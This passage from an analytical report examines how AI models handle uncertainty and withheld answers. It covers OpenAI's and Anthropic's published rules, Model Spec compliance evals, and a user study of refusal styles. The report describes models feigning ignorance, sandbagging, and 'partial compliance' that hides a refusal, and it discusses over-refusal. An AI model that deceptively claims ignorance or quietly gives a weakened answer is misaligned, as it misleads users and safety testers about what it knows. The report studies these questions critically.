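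A more direct test would use a model that is known to withhold facts. Che and colleagues' penalty-trained models are good candidates, since they stopped answering easy trivia questions without losing the answers. Researchers could train a probe on the original model and see whether the probe still picks out the questions that the penalty-trained version can answer. The probe would also have to give low scores to questions like Milne's birth year, where the model recognizes the name but doesn't have the fact.

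## Documents and user studies: what makers ask for and how people react

A model that says "I don't know" might be doing what its developer asked, even if measurements inside the model proved that answer false. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules for their models, and OpenAI's rules allow a model to feign ignorance in some cases.

The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) describes how OpenAI's models should behave and gives examples of good and bad replies. The October 2025 version has detailed guidance on uncertainty. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the December 2025 update mainly added principles for teenagers. The August 2026 update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false premises, so some of the October wording may have changed.

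Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from Claude and, by its own account, plays a crucial role in training.

### A ranking without a threshold

OpenAI's October 2025 rules rank a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and, last, a confident wrong answer. Ordinary accuracy scoring conflicts with this ranking because it gives "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong answer.

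Like any ranking, it doesn't set a threshold for answering or determine when a model should hedge. The two sets of values below are invented, and both fit the ranking.

| | Hedging prevents most of the damage | Hedging prevents little damage |
|---|---|---|
| Confident right answer | 1 | 1 |
| Hedged right answer | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| No answer | 0 | 0 |
| Hedged wrong answer | −1 | −1.5 |
| Confident wrong answer | −4 | −2 |
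| Best policy | Decline below 56% confidence, hedge up to 94%, then answer plainly | Decline below 67%, then answer plainly |

A model that is 80% sure should hedge under the values on the left. Under those on the right, it should never hedge, because hedging makes right answers much less useful and wrong ones only slightly less harmful.

OpenAI tells models to take the stakes into account. They should express uncertainty whenever it "would (or should) influence the user's behavior", and be more explicit when a mistake could cause serious financial loss or physical harm. This agrees with Chow's rule but leaves the model to judge the numbers. OpenAI also tells models to use phrases such as "I think" instead of percentages unless someone asks for a figure. A user who needs to be 95% sure can't tell from "I think" whether the model is 60% or 90% sure.

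### Which abstentions OpenAI accepts

The examples in the Model Spec are more informative than the ranking. In one, a user sends a blurry photograph of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. OpenAI approves of a reply that says the label is hard to read and asks for the drug's name. It rejects both "I can't answer that" and a guess that the pill is ibuprofen. The approved reply abstains, as "I can't answer that" does, but it also tells the user how to get an answer.

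Asking a question isn't always right, though. If someone asks about popular colleges in Rochester, OpenAI wants the model to assume they mean the city in New York, state that assumption, and offer to correct it if it's wrong. OpenAI rejects a reply that only asks which Rochester they mean. A wrong guess here wastes a few seconds of reading, unlike one about a pill, which could injure someone.

Under OpenAI's rules, a model that tries several approaches to a difficult maths problem and then admits it couldn't find the solution has only "minor issues", but one that says "This question is too hard for me" without trying breaks the rules. Training that gives half credit for "I don't know" can teach models to give up without trying.

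OpenAI also rejects some replies that are vague or change the subject. A model asked why one company wants to buy another shouldn't just reply that it's hard to say and all speculation. It should report what is known, suggest likely reasons, and make clear that neither company has confirmed them. A model asked for the story of Tiananmen Square shouldn't describe the square's monuments and cultural heritage without mentioning the 1989 massacre. OpenAI labels that reply as evading the point of the question. It also tells models never to avoid a topic solely because it is sensitive or controversial.

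### When a model may feign ignorance

By default, OpenAI forbids its models from making intentionally untrue statements, which it calls lies of commission, and from deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding, which it calls lies of omission. But it makes exceptions for dangerous information and for instructions explicitly marked as confidential. If a straightforward answer would reveal either, the model should reply as if it didn't know.

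In one example, a user describes a procedure for combining three chemicals and asks whether the model knows of any use for it. The user is trying to confirm a recipe for a weapon. The approved reply begins "I'm not aware of any such applications" and offers to guess what is happening at each step. OpenAI rejects an open refusal because the user could infer from it that the recipe was dangerous. Someone could try many recipes and watch for the one that the model refused to discuss.

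OpenAI calls the approved reply a lie of omission. But if the model recognizes the recipe, the reply is an intentionally untrue statement, which fits OpenAI's definition of a lie of commission. OpenAI prefers an open refusal to either kind of lie, and either kind of lie to revealing confidential information. It says questions like this are extremely unlikely in normal use.

A developer who builds a product on OpenAI's models can also tell a model to pretend it doesn't know something. In one example, a company builds a chatbot called Fred on GPT-4 and tells it to say it doesn't know whether it is based on GPT-4. OpenAI approves of Fred's reply, "I'm not sure", but warns that using a model to mislead people may break its usage policies.

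Anthropic's constitution calls for more openness when Claude declines a task. Claude may keep its reasons to itself, but it should make clear that it isn't helping, like a "transparent conscientious objector". If it does help, it should do its best or say where it is falling short, "rather than deceptively sandbagging its response". Sandbagging here means deliberately giving a weaker answer while implying that it is the model's best. The blogger thezvi quotes the full passage in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*.

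Under this passage, Claude could refuse to discuss the chemical recipe without giving a reason, but claiming to be unaware of any use for it would hide the refusal. An open refusal would give an attacker the clue that OpenAI wants to withhold. But a safety tester who asks an OpenAI model about weapons can't trust the answer "I'm not aware", because the model may be saying it to follow its rules.

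The two companies agree more closely about silent omissions. If a user asks for the daily limit for paracetamol and the reply deliberately leaves it out without saying so, that is a lie of omission by OpenAI's definition and sandbagging by Anthropic's. Adding "I've left out the daily limit" would satisfy Anthropic's passage even without an explanation, although the omission could still be an over-refusal.

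### Whether models follow the rules

OpenAI acknowledges in the Model Spec that its models don't yet fully follow it. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) measured how often the models follow it. With help from models such as GPT-5, they wrote 596 short test conversations covering 225 parts of the document. GPT-5 Thinking graded each reply five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and a reply passed if its median grade was 6 or 7.

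| Model | Replies that passed |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

GPT-5.4 Thinking therefore broke the rules in about 77 of the 596 conversations. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the scores don't reflect how important each rule is or how often it comes up in practice. Part of the improvement since GPT-4o is also expected, because OpenAI changed the rules after it trained the older models.

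The overall scores don't show how well models follow the rules on uncertainty. Even a separate score for one rule would be very rough, because there are fewer than three conversations for each part of the document. The conversations are also simple and everyday, so they provide little evidence of how models respond to attempts to trick them, which is when OpenAI expects models to feign ignorance.

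The grader also can't tell whether a model that replied "I don't know" would have answered correctly. It sees only the rules, the conversation and a short note on what a good reply would contain. These can show that a reply is vague, but a model that falsely claimed ignorance could still get full marks for expressing uncertainty.

### How people rate refusals

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, tested how people react when a chatbot withholds an answer. They recruited 480 people in the United States, and each rated eight replies on 7-point scales. Participants chose topics that interested them and received a question to ask and a harmless or malicious motive for asking it. For example, someone asking how vaccines work might play a medical student doing an assignment, or a speechwriter planning to claim falsely that vaccines are harmful.

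Half of the participants got full answers when their motive was harmless and met some form of refusal when it was malicious. For the other half, it was the other way round. GPT-4o wrote all the replies in advance, using four ways of withholding an answer:

- A flat refusal says only that the chatbot can't answer.
- An explained refusal adds the reason.
- A redirection declines the request but offers related information.
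- Partial compliance seems cooperative but is deliberately vague or incomplete, and never says that it is holding anything back.

Each participant saw every type of refusal once. The table gives the average ratings implied by Zheng and colleagues' regression results. The last two columns show how ethically appropriate the participants found the replies.

| Reply | Helpful | Transparent | Frustrating | Appropriate, harmless motive | Appropriate, malicious motive |
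|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.4 | 5.4 | 2.3 | 6.1 | 5.8 |
| Partial compliance | 4.0 | 4.4 | 3.4 | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Explained refusal | 2.3 | 4.3 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| Redirection | 2.6 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| Flat refusal | 1.7 | 2.7 | 5.2 | 3.1 | 4.1 |

Partial compliance was clearly the most popular way to withhold an answer. It lowered helpfulness by 1.4 points compared with a full answer, while a flat refusal lowered it by 3.7. Giving a reason made a refusal seem much more transparent but only slightly more helpful.

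The last two columns show that the user's motive affected which replies people considered appropriate. People rated a flat refusal about 1.1 points higher when the motive was malicious, and a full answer 0.3 points lower. Since half of all the replies were full answers, the two effects nearly cancel out, so Zheng and colleagues' conclusion that motive had a negligible effect on these ratings is true only on average.

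Going by the paper's own figures, participants playing malicious users were about 0.7 points more satisfied with flat refusals than those playing harmless users, and less frustrated. Yet the paper reports that people with a malicious motive reacted more negatively to refusals. The discrepancy comes from a regression with separate terms for motive, type of reply and whether the chatbot had refused the right person. Because the first two determine the third, the separate terms have no clear meaning, although adding them up still gives the correct average for each group.

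These ratings mostly measure reactions to over-refusal. Zheng and colleagues chose questions that look harmless, such as "What are the benefits of a balanced diet?", and the full answers contained nothing dangerous. A speechwriter could misuse an accurate explanation of vaccines, but it would be odd to refuse one that any encyclopedia contains. People might react very differently to a refusal to explain how to make a nerve agent.

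### Popular replies that hide a refusal

Zheng and colleagues define partial compliance as a form of strategic vagueness, and they write that it creates an illusion of compliance. One of the sample replies they gave GPT-4o says that some processes involve several chemical reactions at varying temperatures, with results that depend on the environment. Of the four types of reply, only partial compliance hid the fact that the chatbot was withholding something, yet participants found it about as transparent as an explained refusal. They didn't see the full answer to the same question, so they couldn't know exactly what was missing.

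Zheng and colleagues call partial compliance the optimal strategy, but their evidence shows only that people like it. A friendly reply that leaves out the daily limit for paracetamol without saying so could be popular and still mislead someone with a headache.

A chatbot could give the same general information and say what it has left out, but the experiment didn't test this. The closest response it tested was redirection, which people found 1.4 points less helpful than partial compliance. However, a chatbot that redirects both admits to declining and moves to a related subject, so it is unclear which of these people disliked. If they mainly disliked the change of subject, a partial answer that admits the omission might be almost as popular as one that doesn't.

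### What ratings do to training

Many developers train models with a reward model, a program that learns from people's choices which replies they prefer. Zheng and colleagues gave the five types of reply to five reward models and to GPT-4o acting as a judge. The models often ranked partial compliance last among the refusals, and several ranked a flat refusal first when the user's motive was malicious. The nine language models in the study also used partial compliance less than other kinds of refusal.

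They see this as a failure to reflect what users want. But a reward model that marks down deliberate vagueness may help train more honest models, whether or not dishonesty is what lowers the score. The reward models' rankings also differed. On a set of questions that sound harmful, two of the models ranked full compliance first whatever the motive. The language models date from 2024 and 2025, and OpenAI has since adopted safe completions as its refusal style.

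The experiment covered styles of refusal, so it doesn't show whether raters or reward models penalize honest uncertainty. If they do, the effect on training could be large. Suppose raters give a confident answer 6 points if they think it is right and 1 if they notice it is wrong, and give "I don't know" 2. If they catch every error, a model scores higher on average by answering whenever it is more than 20% sure. If they miss a fifth of the errors, even an answer that is certain to be wrong averages 2 points, the same as "I don't know". If they miss more than that, the model scores higher by always answering. Even a mild dislike of uncertainty can therefore favor guessing if raters often miss errors.

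User feedback can also lead a developer to reduce hedging. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that an update to GPT-5.3 Instant would reduce "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing". It said that the changes reflected user feedback and that the new version was more accurate. Dropping a caveat from an answer that is almost certainly right is an improvement, and OpenAI's ranking puts a confident right answer first. But the announcement doesn't give the error rate for the answers that lost caveats, so readers can't tell from it whether the update removed only caveats of this kind.

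To find out whether hedging helps people, an experiment has to check whether their final answers are right, not just how much they trust the hedged ones. Suppose a system answers 100 questions, gets 30 wrong, and adds "I'm not sure" to 40 of its answers. Users look up those 40 and find the right answer each time, but believe the other 60. If the hedged answers include 25 of the 30 errors, users end up with 5 false beliefs. If the system hedges at random, the hedged answers include only about 12 of the errors, and users end up with about 18 false beliefs. Users rely on the system for 60 answers in both cases and might be equally annoyed by the 40 hedges, so measuring reliance or annoyance might not reveal the difference.
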